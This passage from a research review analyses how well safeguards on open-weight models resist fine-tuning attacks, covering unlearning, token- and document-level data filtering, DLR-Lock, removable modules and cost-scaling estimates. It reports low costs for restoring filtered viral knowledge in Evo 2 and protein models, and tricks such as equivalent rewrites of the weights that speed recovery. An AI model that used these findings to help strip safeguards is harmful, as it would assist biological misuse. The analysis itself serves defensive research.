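The choice of form changed the results about as much as filtering did. Rosati and colleagues suggest that, after accounting for this, filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance, but their results don't support so strong a conclusion. On the questions that weren't part of the attack, which are the better test of regained knowledge, the filtered model in its faster form was still six points behind the unfiltered one. With only three runs, both that gap and its narrowing from 15 points could be due to chance. An attacker could also look for a faster form of the unfiltered model. Lastly, 293 steps on exam questions is a very different attack from the 10,000 steps on scientific papers in *Deep Ignorance*.

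The experiment weakens any claim based on counting steps from the model's released form. In the only run that made the comparison, rewriting a small language model in an equivalent form after unlearning cut the steps needed for recovery from 280 to 25. Rosati and colleagues conclude that a guarantee must hold for the fastest equivalent form an attacker can reach and limit how much progress the attack can make at each point along its path.

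### Defences that don't slow convergence

The linear-cost limit applies to defences that increase the number of training steps an attacker needs. The theorem doesn't rule out self-destructing defences such as SEAM, which don't rely on adding steps. The evidence against them is only experimental, such as the longer attacks that Zloczower and colleagues ran on CTRAP and SDD.

Another way around the theorem is to make each training step require more computing resources. Sakamoto and colleagues, at Apple, use the fact that training a model needs more memory than running it. A running model can discard each layer's results once the next layer has used them, but training normally has to keep them to work out how to change the weights. Their method, DLR-Lock, replaces parts of the model with much deeper and narrower ones that compute nearly the same outputs. The modified model needs somewhat more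 computing resources to run and a lot more to train.

Under the paper's strict definition, a model is locked by a given factor if the feasible attack that needs the fewest resources needs at least that many times as many as it would on the original model, for every task and every level of performance. The paper proves a much narrower result. If the attacker uses the simplest form of fine-tuning and needs as much text as before, the resources required rise at least in proportion to the width of the model divided by the width of the new narrow layers.

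In tests on a model with 0.6 billion weights, fine-tuning the locked model to its best result took at least 6.4 times as many operations as getting the original to the same result, and the locked model never matched the original's best. Locking also cost the model some ability before any attack, lowering its MMLU score from 40.3 to 36.8 per cent, and made harmless fine-tuning just as compute-intensive. None of the stronger attacks tested allowed adaptation with little computation, but the tests don't rule out a feasible attack that would. Converting the model back to an ordinary one takes about as much computation as locking it did, and one group could do this and publish the result.

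Sakamoto and colleagues also suggest why training a model to resist training has worked so badly: the defender has to use optimisation to find weights from which optimisation fails. In an image-recognition network, they tried to raise curvature by training while keeping the outputs the same. None of their runs raised it much, even though a simple rescaling of the weights does so without changing the outputs. This is suggestive, but it comes from one small network.

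The SpecDef paper recommends exploring methods other than training, such as hardware that checks what software is running or encryption that permits only certain computations. These methods might give security guarantees, but a model that people can run only under these conditions is no longer open-weight in the usual sense.

### Guarantees against limited attackers

An attacker with few training steps or little data is easier to reason about. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, define a model as protected against a class of attackers if none of them can raise the forbidden ability above a set level while keeping the model useful. But they prove a bound for only one small training step, where the part of the attacker's gradient that affects the forbidden ability limits the gain. They also construct two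 models with identical outputs that gain different amounts from the same step, so suppressing a model's answers doesn't guarantee a limit on the gain from even one step.

The closest thing to a working guarantee is a theorem by Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*. They measure a model's margin, which is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct next token minus that of the strongest competitor. Let Δ be the average margin on the forgotten material minus the same average for a model that never saw it. Their method trains the model until Δ is well below zero. After N further steps by an attacker,

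Δ_N ≤ Δ₀ + N·s·G + ½·N·s²·K + c

Here s is the longest step the attacker may take, G and K limit how quickly the margin and its slope can change, and c is a small correction. Suppose Δ₀ is −30 and the terms that grow with N add at most 0.1 per step. Then, ignoring c, no attacker in the class can raise Δ to zero in fewer than 300 steps, whatever data or training method they use.

This lower bound on an attacker's effort holds for every attacker in the class, which includes only those who take short steps and stay within a fixed region of weights. It doesn't cover an attacker who suddenly rewrites the weights into a distant equivalent form. Measured attacks took ten to a hundred times as much effort as the bound requires, and Yin and colleagues rely on experiments for their practical claims. Those experiments used models of up to 8 billion weights, mostly on made-up facts about fictional authors,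 and gave attackers at most 100 of the forgotten examples. On the smallest model, the method cut the average overlap between the attacked model's answers and the forgotten text from 0.41 to 0.18, but usefulness on the retained material fell from 0.27 to 0.11.

Limits on data have experimental support but no comparable theorem. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that attackers recovered far less of the forgotten knowledge when they lacked the forgotten examples and used indirect substitutes. When their data included those examples, enough passes through it recovered the knowledge despite every unlearning method in the study.

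### No general proof either way

There appears to be no published proof that every safeguard on open weights must be removable with little computing. The only limit that applies to all safeguards is that an attacker with enough computing can train a comparable model instead, either from scratch or, as Sakamoto and colleagues add, on the protected model's outputs. Below that amount of computing, no theorem rules out even a safeguard that would take a tenth as much computing to remove as the model took to train.

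No one seems to have proved that a full-size language model will keep its safeguards against every attacker with a realistic budget. Such a proof would have to show that any successful attack would exceed that budget, including attacks that use equivalent rewritings of the model and methods nobody has invented yet. Existing guarantees apply only when the attacker is restricted in what they may do, and someone who has downloaded the weights can ignore those restrictions.

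## Mid-2026: whether falling computing costs outrun any safeguard

A safeguard that costs $100,000 to remove today will cost less to remove next year, even if nobody finds a better attack, because computing keeps getting cheaper. The 2026 Forum essay that put the cost of undoing pretraining data filtering at about $200 also calculates how strong a safeguard would have to be today to keep out an attacker with $10,000 for three years. Three years is an assumption about how long it might take to put other defences in place. The writer is mainly concerned with biological misuse, and the essay grew out of conversations with Aaron Maiwald, whose own team estimated the cost of undoing that filtering at $50.

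### The training-cost ceiling

An attacker can always train an equivalent model instead, so circumventing even the best safeguard never has to cost more than that training. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026), a paper on protecting images from AI editing, accepts a similar limit for image generators. It excludes attackers who train a replacement on the protected model's outputs, because no defence in the weights could stop them, even in principle.

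The real ceiling may be much lower. The Forum essay points out that pretraining covers huge amounts of data irrelevant to the intended misuse, while an attacker who fine-tunes may need only the relevant part. Training on another model's outputs, known as distillation, can also take much less compute than the original training. Anson Ho gives an early example in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing. DistilBERT, a compressed copy of the language model BERT, kept 97 per cent of the original's capabilities for 3 per cent of the training compute. At that ratio, copying a model that cost $10 million to train would cost $300,000. Distillation wouldn't restore knowledge that data filtering had kept out of the protected model, but it does get around defences that make a particular set of weights hard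 to train.

Measured circumvention costs are far below the ceiling. The essay's main example is Evo 2, a model with 40 billion weights that was trained on DNA sequences from more than 128,000 species at an estimated cost of $10 million. Its developers had left out data on viruses that infect humans. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a post from Princeton's technology-policy centre, CITP, reports that researchers restored the missing capability in a version with 7 billion weights, using 50 steps and less than an hour on one H100 chip. At the $5 per chip-hour that Maiwald and colleagues use, that comes to less than $5.

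### How long a safeguard lasts

Suppose that removing a safeguard costs S today and that the cost falls by a factor of r each year. After t years it is S/rᵗ. An attacker with a budget of B can afford it once S/rᵗ = B, so the protection period is

t = ln(S/B) / ln(r)

The essay uses two values of r. Hardware improvements alone cut the price of computing by a factor of about 1.4 each year. Algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods and data, cuts the computing needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 3 each year, for a combined factor of 3 × 1.4 = 4.2. The writer treats 1.4 as a floor and 4.2 as a central but uncertain estimate, since algorithmic progress tends to come in jumps.

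How long a safeguard lasts grows only with the logarithm of the cost of removing it. Making a safeguard ten times as expensive to remove adds 6.8 years at the slow rate, but only 1.6 years at the fast one.

Solving for S gives the strength a safeguard needs today, S = B · rᵗ. To hold a $10,000 barrier for three years, it needs

$10,000 × 1.4³ ≈ $27,000 at the slow rate

$10,000 × 4.2³ ≈ $741,000 at the fast rate

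The essay rounds the second figure to $700,000. Pretraining data filtering, at $200, falls short by a factor of 137 at the slow rate and about 3,700 at the fast rate.

The same formula gives the longest protection that any safeguard could offer. A perfect safeguard on Evo 2 would cost as much to remove as the model cost to train, $10 million. At the fast rate, the removal cost would fall to $100,000 after 3.2 years and $10,000 after 4.8. At the slow rate, it would take 13.7 and 20.5 years. For the fast rate, the essay gives about 4 and about 6 years, which is slightly too long. Rounding up to whole years would explain the 4 but not the 6.

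Safeguards can protect smaller models for much less time. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained took 15,632 chip-hours each, or about $78,000 at $5 an hour. Even a perfect safeguard on one of them would keep out an attacker with $10,000 for only 1.4 years if computing costs fall at the fast rate, or 6.1 years at the slow one. If the fast rate is right, no amount of research on safeguards could protect such a model against that attacker for three years.

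### Checking the two rates

The slow rate holds up well. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* finds that the performance a dollar buys has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026, gives the same rate. Using this rate raises the three-year requirement from $27,000 to $33,000, with a range of $25,000 to $46,000 across the confidence interval.

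Growth in performance per dollar varied widely around the average. It was only about 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then performance per dollar roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A safeguard released just before a new generation of chips could lose much of its strength sooner than the formula predicts. Epoch AI also uses purchase prices and theoretical peak performance, but an attacker is more likely to rent chips, and rental prices depend on spare capacity.

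The algorithmic part is far less certain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, sets out three similar estimates. Epoch AI had found that the training compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed that the yearly factor was about 4. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated about 3, but for the cost of running models. It found that the price of a given benchmark performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year, and arrived at 3 by looking only at open models and removing the fall in hardware prices. Its estimate therefore doesn't independently confirm a rate for training.

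Ho now favours a higher number for training, with a best guess in the February newsletter that software progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of 10 each year (80 per cent interval: 2 to 50). Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Developers often keep their training compute secret, the statistical models rest on doubtful assumptions, and models can do better on benchmarks than in real use. One critic argued that the true rate could be up to nine times slower than one of Ho's earlier estimates.

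*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, gives higher estimates still. It looks at the least computing that any later model needed to match an existing capability. That amount fell by a median factor of 16 a year across capability levels, and by a factor of about 60 in a weighted average. This measure is closer than most to what an attacker would care about, since someone training a replacement for a released model is trying to match a capability that already exists. The estimate is also very sensitive to the weighting, as the gap between 16 and 60 shows.

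The table compares the essay's rates with Epoch AI's. The last row multiplies Epoch AI's hardware rate by Ho's best guess for software.

| Yearly fall in cost | Strength needed today to hold $10,000 for three years | Perfect safeguard on Evo 2: years to $100,000 | Years to $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4× (essay, hardware) | $27,000 | 13.7 | 20.5 |
| 1.49× (Epoch AI, hardware) | $33,000 | 11.5 | 17.3 |
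| 4.2× (essay, with algorithms) | $741,000 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 14.9× (Epoch AI, with software) | $33 million | 1.7 | 2.6 |

In the last row, the required strength is more than Evo 2 cost to train, so even a perfect safeguard on it would fail before the three years were up. Ho's interval for software is so wide that the requirement could be anywhere from about $265,000 to $4 billion. All of these software estimates come from language models and may not apply to a DNA model.

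### How resistance would have to grow with model size

The $200 and $50 estimates are for models with about 7 billion weights, and the most capable models are much larger. When the essay appeared, its writer knew of no published measurement of how tamper resistance changes with size. The essay therefore assumes a power law:

C = C₀ · (N/N₀)ᵏ

C is the circumvention cost for a model with N weights, C₀ is the known cost at N₀ = 7 billion, and k is the scaling exponent. If k is 1, a model ten times as large costs ten times as much to tamper with. This is expected if the attack needs the same amount of text at every size, because computing per token grows in proportion to the number of weights. k is above 1 if larger models take more text to restore, and below 1 if they take less.

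Setting C equal to the strength needed for t years of protection gives

k = ln(B · rᵗ / C₀) / ln(N/N₀)

The table gives the k needed to keep out a $10,000 attacker for three years. At the slow rate, for example, the cost of an attack has to rise from $200 to $27,000, a 137-fold increase. A model with 70 billion weights is ten times as large as the starting one, so k has to be log₁₀(137), or 2.14.

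| Cost at 7 billion weights | Yearly fall in cost | k needed at 70 billion weights | k needed at 700 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 1.4× | 2.74 | 1.37 |
| $50 | 4.2× | 4.17 | 2.09 |
| $200 | 1.4× | 2.14 | 1.07 |
| $200 | 4.2× | 3.57 | 1.78 |
| $10,000 | 1.4× | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| $10,000 | 4.2× | 1.87 | 0.93 |

The essay concludes that to protect models with fewer than a trillion weights, a safeguard probably has to scale with a k above 1 or be ten to a hundred times better than the best current one. It says that at 70 billion weights, a k below 1 is viable only at the slow rate and with a starting cost of at least $10,000. The formula is less strict. At the slow rate with k equal to 1, a starting cost of about $2,700 is enough at that size, which is 14 times the $200 estimate rather than 50 times, and $274 is enough at 700 billion weights. So data filtering might already come close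 to the target on a very large model, if the $200 estimate, the slow rate and linear scaling are all correct. If the starting cost is really $50, data filtering falls short by a factor of five.

Some of the larger exponents in the table are hard to believe. Training compute grows with the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens, and developers tend to increase both together, so a model ten times as large takes around a hundred times as much compute to train. This means the ceiling grows with an exponent of about 2. If k were 3.57, circumvention cost would rise from about 1/390 of the ceiling at 7 billion weights to nearly a tenth of it at 70 billion, and nobody has suggested a mechanism that would cause this.

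The writer suspects that k is below 1 for many safeguards, because larger models learn more from each example and are better at working out missing facts from related ones. An attacker may therefore need less text. Researchers have since begun to measure k. Many of the largest models also use only a fraction of their weights for each token, which could help the attacker. The computing needed for fine-tuning depends mainly on that fraction, so a model with a trillion weights may take much less computing to retrain than one of the same size that uses all its weights.

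If tamper resistance grows quickly with model size, the essay recommends focusing on safeguards for large models and giving up on small ones, whose safeguards will become trivial to undo. It also gives low priority to any safeguard with a k of 1 or less, unless the safeguard has a purpose other than raising computing costs. This second recommendation seems too strict, because for the largest models, a safeguard with linear scaling and a starting cost of a few thousand dollars would easily meet the three-year target at the slow rate.

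### Fine-tuning may not get cheaper as fast as pretraining

The weakest step in the essay's argument is applying its fast rate, which comes from research on pretraining, to fine-tuning as well. According to Epoch AI, most of the software gains plausibly come from better training data, along with a few design changes that help more as developers use more computing. In one study that Ho describes, the Transformer (the design behind modern language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶.

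Someone who downloads a model's weights has to take the design as it is, and the benefits of better pretraining data are already in the model. To cut computing costs by more than cheaper chips would, the attacker needs better fine-tuning methods or better data on the dangerous subject. Research on pretraining only sometimes provides these.

However, attacks have sometimes improved faster than either of the essay's rates. The computing needed to remove refusals from a large Llama model fell more than tenfold between 2023 and 2024, from tens of GPU-hours to minutes. And when Rosati and colleagues rewrote a small unlearned model in an equivalent form, recovering the removed knowledge took about an eleventh as many steps. A discovery like this cuts S to a fraction of its old value too suddenly for an annual rate to describe. Refusals are easier to remove than missing knowledge is to restore,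 though, so the Llama trend may not apply to data filtering.

It helps to give the two routes separate rates. Let r_f be the yearly fall in the cost of fine-tuning, r_p the yearly fall in the cost of training a replacement, and T the cost of training that replacement today. Protection ends when either route becomes affordable:

protection period = the smaller of ln(S/B) / ln(r_f) and ln(T/B) / ln(r_p)

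Suppose a model cost $10 million to train, its safeguard costs $100,000 to remove by fine-tuning, and an attacker has $10,000. If fine-tuning gets cheaper only through better hardware, the attacker can't afford to remove the safeguard for 6.8 years. But if training a replacement model gets 4.2 times cheaper each year, the attacker can afford to train one after 4.8 years. From then on, strengthening the safeguard would not help, because the attacker could train a model without it.

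This changes the three-year target considerably. The safeguard itself may need to cost only $27,000 to remove, as long as the model would cost at least $741,000 to replace. At Epoch AI's higher combined rate, that replacement cost rises to at least $33 million. Many small models don't meet even the lower threshold. For a large model that does, the pessimistic figures still help estimate how long any safeguard could last, but they no longer help much in determining how strong it has to be.

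The ceiling is also rising for the newest models. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training frontier models has been growing by a factor of 3.5 a year. If the cost of a replacement falls by a factor of 4.2 a year, the ceiling for each new year's frontier model takes about ten months longer to fall to a given level than the previous year's did. But an attacker can use the oldest and cheapest model that can do the job, and that model's ceiling only falls.

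### Data, skill and laboratory work

Attackers also have to pay for things other than computing. If these cost F, then only B − F is left for removing the safeguard, and the strength it needs today is

S = (B − F) · rᵗ

If an attacker with $10,000 has to spend $8,000 of it on data and failed runs, the three-year requirement drops from $27,000 to about $5,500 at the slow rate, and from $741,000 to $148,000 at the fast one. If this spending, F, exceeds the whole budget, the attacker can't succeed at any computing price. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that suitable data might cost tens of thousands of dollars, which would put a $10,000 attacker in that position, at least until someone publishes the data.

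Tse and colleagues expect the risk from the largest models to be concentrated among well-resourced attackers, because running and fine-tuning these models takes substantial computing and technical expertise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise singles out highly motivated malicious actors as the main concern.

But F may also be falling as AI agents take over more of the engineering. *The Price of Progress* reports that the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, so an attacker's engineering help may be getting cheaper faster than the chips. If so, the cost of skill is an unreliable barrier over three years.

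The cost of laboratory work is the hardest to judge. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that agents may increasingly link specialised biological software into whole workflows, including planning experiments and automating laboratories. This could make biological capabilities more accessible, though the Forum presents it as a possibility, not a measured result.

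*How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, gives some reason to think that lack of skill is not the only thing preventing people from carrying out biological attacks. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet such attacks are extremely rare. The deadliest in modern American history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that people with the skills don't necessarily want to use them this way. That is more reassuring about trained biologists than about people who have the motive but lack the training, whom a capable model would help most.

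The formula should therefore use the budget of the few people or groups who want to cause such harm, and $10,000 may be far too low for some of them. A group that can equip a laboratory might have $1 million. To stop that group for three years, a safeguard would have to cost $2.7 million to remove at the slow rate and $74 million at the fast rate. A perfect safeguard on Evo 2 would stop it for 6.8 years at the slow rate and 1.6 years at the fast rate.

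## 2026: whether larger models are harder to tamper with

The Forum essay calculated how steeply circumvention cost would have to rise with model size, but had no data on how steeply it actually rises. In 2026, several groups trained the same kind of model at many sizes, with and without a safeguard. One group measured recovery finely enough to give a first estimate of the scaling exponent k.

These studies measure suppression and circumvention cost, which are easy to confuse. Suppression is how much worse a safeguarded model does on the forbidden subject than an unprotected model of the same size. Circumvention cost is how much work an attacker must do to close that gap. Suppose that filtering lowers a small model's biology score by 1 point and a large model's by 30. The filter suppresses far more in the large model, but if an afternoon of fine-tuning closes either gap, the large model is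 no safer from an attacker willing to spend that long. The exponent k describes only circumvention cost.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

The filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed whole documents. A gardening page may contain one sentence about an infection, and a document filter must either discard the whole page or keep the sentence. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. About 77 per cent of the documents in their training data contained at least one medical token. Their document classifier flagged 18 per cent of the documents, and only half of the tokens in those were medical.

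To label tokens, they first used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into features that people can interpret. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated several medical features, then trained a small classifier on those labels and ran it over all the training data. One version of the method, called loss masking, keeps the medical tokens in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them. The other, called removal, also replaces those tokens in the input with a placeholder.

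Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and measured suppression as a slowdown:

slowdown = C / C_b

The slowdown is C/C_b, where C is the computing used to train the filtered model and C_b is the computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well. At 1.8 billion weights, document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30. Token removal gave a slowdown of more than 7,000, so the model trained with it predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. The token-removal model also scored near chance on two medical exams and did slightly worse in biology, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

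The slowdown grew with model size. Prediction loss falls roughly as a power of computing, L ∝ C^(−α), and filtering lowers the exponent for medical text from α_b to α_f. Setting the two losses equal gives

slowdown ∝ C^(1 − α_f/α_b)

If filtering halved the exponent, for example, a hundred times as much computing would multiply the slowdown by ten. The reported slowdowns are so large because, under the same formula, loss falls slowly as computing grows, so a moderate difference in loss corresponds to a much larger difference in computing. The larger filtered models still improved at predicting medical text, but more slowly than the unfiltered ones.

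Even a small increase in labelling errors made the filter much less effective, and starting it 40 per cent of the way through training weakened it about tenfold. Rathi and Radford also found that token removal made it easier to teach a model to refuse medical questions while still answering others, whereas document filtering made this harder.

They warn that the trend with size could reverse. A capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from a few that a user supplies. They call for tests on models with more than 7 billion weights.

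### Undoing the filter

For the recovery tests, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on medical text until it matched an unfiltered model of the same size at predicting such text. They compared filtering with RMU, the unlearning method also compared with TAR. At 1.8 billion weights, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as much text as undoing RMU, while undoing loss masking took 3 times as much and undoing token removal 13 times as much.

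Undoing token removal therefore took about nine times as much text as undoing document filtering, although token removal's slowdown was more than 200 times as large. This is probably because the slowdown measures the computing needed to train a model from scratch, while an attacker starts with a model already trained on English and a good deal of biology. A developer who quoted the figure of 7,000 as a measure of tamper resistance would greatly overstate it.

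*DETER* (2026) runs a similar test on a different method, which suppresses the unwanted ability during pretraining. The computing needed to undo this suppression rose more than fivefold from the smallest model to the largest. At 1.03 billion weights, undoing it took about 20 times as much fine-tuning as undoing document filtering, and this advantage seems to grow with model size.

RMU showed no such growth in *DETER*. It stayed close to filtering at every size, and the reported ratios imply that in the largest model it took about 1.5 times as much fine-tuning to undo as document filtering. Rathi and Radford had found roughly the reverse. Together, the two results suggest that document filtering and unlearning are about equally easy to undo at one or two billion weights. That is hard to reconcile with the roughly tenfold advantage over post-training defences that O'Brien and colleagues found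 at 6.9 billion. But the studies also differ in what they tested. Medicine is a broad subject, and a model can get better at predicting medical prose without learning many specific facts, while O'Brien and colleagues tested specialised knowledge with exam questions.

### Removable modules

Filtering gives a developer one model that lacks the dangerous knowledge. A developer who also wants a complete model, perhaps for vetted laboratories, has to pretrain a second one. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to get both from a single training run. Its method, GRAM, adds small modules to each layer of the model, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology, the virology module always learns from the text, while the rest of the model learns from it only part of the time. Knowledge of virology therefore collects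 in the module, which the developer could delete before publishing the weights.

The team tried this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, which stood in for a company's private code. Deleting a module left the model with about as little knowledge of the subject as filtering the training data did. It also took a fifth of the compute, because one training run replaced five separately filtered models.

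GRAM did better than filtering when half the training data had no subject labels. The model trained with GRAM predicted text on the removed subjects only as well as an unprotected model would after 60 per cent of its training, compared with 85 per cent for filtering, which left the unlabelled documents in the training data. The researchers suspect that once a module starts to specialise, it also absorbs what the model learns from similar unlabelled text. GRAM's advantage could matter a good deal in practice, since no developer can label everything.

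Roland and colleagues also trained models from 50 million to 5 billion weights. Suppression grew with model size for both filtering and GRAM. They think this is because a small model's skill at predicting virology papers is mostly general language skill, which it can learn from any text, while more of a large model's skill comes from knowing virology.

Their tampering tests provide less evidence about the effect of size. In a small experiment with models trained on children's stories, GRAM withstood fine-tuning about as well as filtering did. Fine-tuning raised the GRAM model from 77 to 86 per cent on the same scale and a filtered model from 78 to 87. A model protected by unlearning went from 84 to 98 per cent, almost full recovery.

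In the tests across sizes, larger models regained less of the missing ability. But every model got the same small sample of text, about half a million tokens per subject. That was roughly a fifth of the text on the subject used to pretrain the smallest unprotected model, and only 0.2 per cent of that used for the largest. This trend would be expected even if full recovery were no harder in a large model. The results do suggest that an attacker who can't get more data gains less from a larger model, but nobody continued the attack long enough to show how hard full recovery would be. The team also trained only one model of each kind at 2 and 5 billion weights.

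### Protein models from 8 million to 3 billion weights

Maiwald and colleagues did measure full recovery, in protein language models. These models treat a protein as a sentence with amino acids in place of words, and they are trained to predict amino acids that researchers have hidden. Biologists use them to study and design proteins, and developers usually publish the weights. The models are also far smaller than the leading chatbots, so retraining them takes less computing power.

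The team pretrained models of five sizes on about 315 billion tokens each. It trained some on the full dataset and others on versions with viral proteins filtered out. The narrowest filter removed about 0.1 per cent of the entries and the broadest removed 4.8 per cent, including proteins that only resemble viral ones.

The table shows results for the broadest filter. The second column gives the increase in prediction loss on viral proteins, in nats, the usual unit for such losses. The last two columns give the computing and the price needed for the filtered model to match an unfiltered model of the same size. One exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ computing operations, and the prices assume $4 per chip-hour.

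| Weights | Extra loss on viral proteins | Computing to recover (exaFLOPs) | Cost to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.007 | under 0.04 | under $0.15 |
| 35 million | 0.020 | under 0.04 | under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.086 | 0.29–0.44 | $1.00–$1.50 |
| 650 million | 0.161 | 4.1–4.6 | $14–$15 |
| 3 billion | 0.259 | 14–24 | $47–$79 |

Suppression clearly grew with model size. It was also selective, since the loss on non-viral proteins changed by less than 0.01 nats at every size.

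A more practical test gave similar results. Maiwald and colleagues asked the models to rank mutations by their effect on a protein and compared the rankings with laboratory measurements. For viral proteins, a slightly narrower filter had no significant effect on the smaller models, but it lowered the average correlation by 0.068 at 650 million weights and by 0.124 at 3 billion. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99 per cent as much on other proteins.

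The filter worked unevenly, however. In the 3-billion-weight model, about three quarters of the lost ability to predict viral proteins came from a single family of viruses, which the unfiltered model predicted best. In the 650-million-weight model, the size for which the paper gives this breakdown, pathogens on official control lists accounted for only about 5 per cent of the loss. A filter that looks strong on average may have reduced the model's ability to predict the proteins its developer was most worried about by much less.

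Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored average performance at every size. In the largest model, this took between 1/400 and 1/240 of the computing used in pretraining, so the safeguard fell far short of making removal as demanding as training a new model. Recovery slightly worsened predictions for other proteins, but much less than it improved predictions for viral ones. After further training on laboratory data, the recovered model performed almost exactly like one that had never had the safeguard.

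The team also trained the filtered 3-billion-weight model only on permitted data, namely laboratory results for non-viral proteins, and its average correlation on the viral tests rose from 0.141 to 0.214. That closed 63 per cent of the gap to the unfiltered model's starting score, though the unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed 0.091 ahead. In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, training on unrelated text had restored none of the filtered knowledge. Viral and non-viral proteins presumably follow many of the same patterns, whereas a specialised fact about a pathogen can't be worked out from an encyclopaedia article on something else.

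### A first estimate of k

The recovery intervals make it possible to estimate k, which Maiwald and colleagues did not do. Costs at two model sizes are enough to solve the power law for k. The cost in each interval is uncertain, so a reasonable central value is its geometric mean: 0.36 exaFLOPs at 150 million weights, 4.3 at 650 million and 18.3 at 3 billion. Over the whole range, then,

k ≈ ln(18.3/0.36) / ln(3,000/150) ≈ 1.3

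The next table gives the same calculation for each step. Its last column shows the lowest and highest values calculated from the ends of the intervals.

| Step in size | Central k | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million to 650 million | 1.7 | 1.5–1.9 |
| 650 million to 3 billion | 0.9 | 0.7–1.2 |
| 150 million to 3 billion | 1.3 | 1.2–1.5 |

This is a rough calculation from three points, not a result in the paper. Each point comes from a single training run, so the ranges don't include variation between runs. The two smallest models can't be used because they had already recovered when the researchers first checked.

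If the drop from 1.7 to 0.9 means that growth in the compute needed for recovery really is levelling off, a value near 1 is a better guide to larger models than the overall figure of 1.3. But the mutation test doesn't show the same levelling. Recovery in that test took 0.6 to 1.2 exaFLOPs at 650 million weights and 4.8 to 7.1 at 3 billion, which gives a k of about 1.3 for that step, with a possible range of 0.9 to 1.6. Together, the tests suggest that k was around 1, possibly a little above it.

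The compute estimates are probably too high for the dangerous part of the missing ability. Their intervals come from the group of proteins that took longest to recover, which includes many from viruses that infect bacteria. At 650 million weights, recovering proteins from pathogens on official control lists took 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs, about a third as much. The value of k for these proteins may also differ from the estimates above.

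### Do larger models need more data to recover?

Maiwald and colleagues had expected larger models to need fewer tokens to recover. The Forum essay had similarly suggested that k would often be below 1.

Larger models improved faster with each step of fine-tuning, but filtering had also suppressed their performance more, leaving a wider gap between them and the unfiltered models. In the models tested, larger models needed more tokens overall to circumvent the filtering, partly because this wider gap outweighed their faster learning.

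The evidence that larger models need more tokens is stronger at the lower end of the size range. The model with 650 million weights needed two to four times as many tokens as the one with 150 million. From 650 million to 3 billion, the interval is too wide to tell whether the number increases. The larger model uses 4.1 times as much computing per token, so its 14 to 24 exaFLOPs correspond to between 0.7 and 1.4 times as many tokens. On the mutation test, which the team checked more often at that size, the largest model did need more tokens.

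Maiwald and colleagues say this is contrary to what Rathi and Radford found with models based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. In those models, recovery took a smaller share of the pretraining effort as size increased. But Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining data, roughly in proportion to their size, while the protein models all got the same amount.

Suppose a model grows tenfold and an attacker needs three times as many tokens. If the developer also used ten times as much pretraining data, the ratio of the attacker's tokens to pretraining tokens falls to 30 per cent of what it was. If the amount of pretraining data stayed the same, the ratio triples. In both cases the attacker needs thirty times as much compute, because each token also takes ten times as much compute to process, and k is about 1.5.

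So both findings can be true, and much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of denominator. When pretraining data grows in proportion to model size, a falling share means only that k is below 2, the exponent for pretraining. For medical text and models of this size, that rules out the steepest exponents in the earlier calculation, but k could still be 1.3 or below 1.

### Evidence from Evo 2

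Protein models trained for an experiment may not behave like models that people download. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, had already tested the version of Evo 2 with 7 billion weights. They fine-tuned one copy on viruses that infect humans, which the filter had excluded, and a control copy on viruses that infect bacteria.

The first copy became much better at predicting the sequences it had trained on. On viruses that neither copy had seen, it did slightly better than the control, but the difference was not statistically significant. The clearest sign of recovery came from a prediction task relevant to misuse, again on an unseen virus. The first copy scored 0.59, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.8 for a specialised tool. The original model and the control did no better than guessing.

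Black and colleagues had no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare with, so nobody knows whether 0.59 is a small part of the ability that filtering removed or nearly all of it. Specialised tools often beat large general models on such tasks. Princeton CITP, which described a faster recovery on the same model, also reports that harmful knowledge may survive in the hidden layers of such models despite the filter. If so, an attacker may need to teach the model less than the list of excluded data suggests. Both tests used only one size of model, so they can't be used to estimate k.

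### Extrapolating to the largest models

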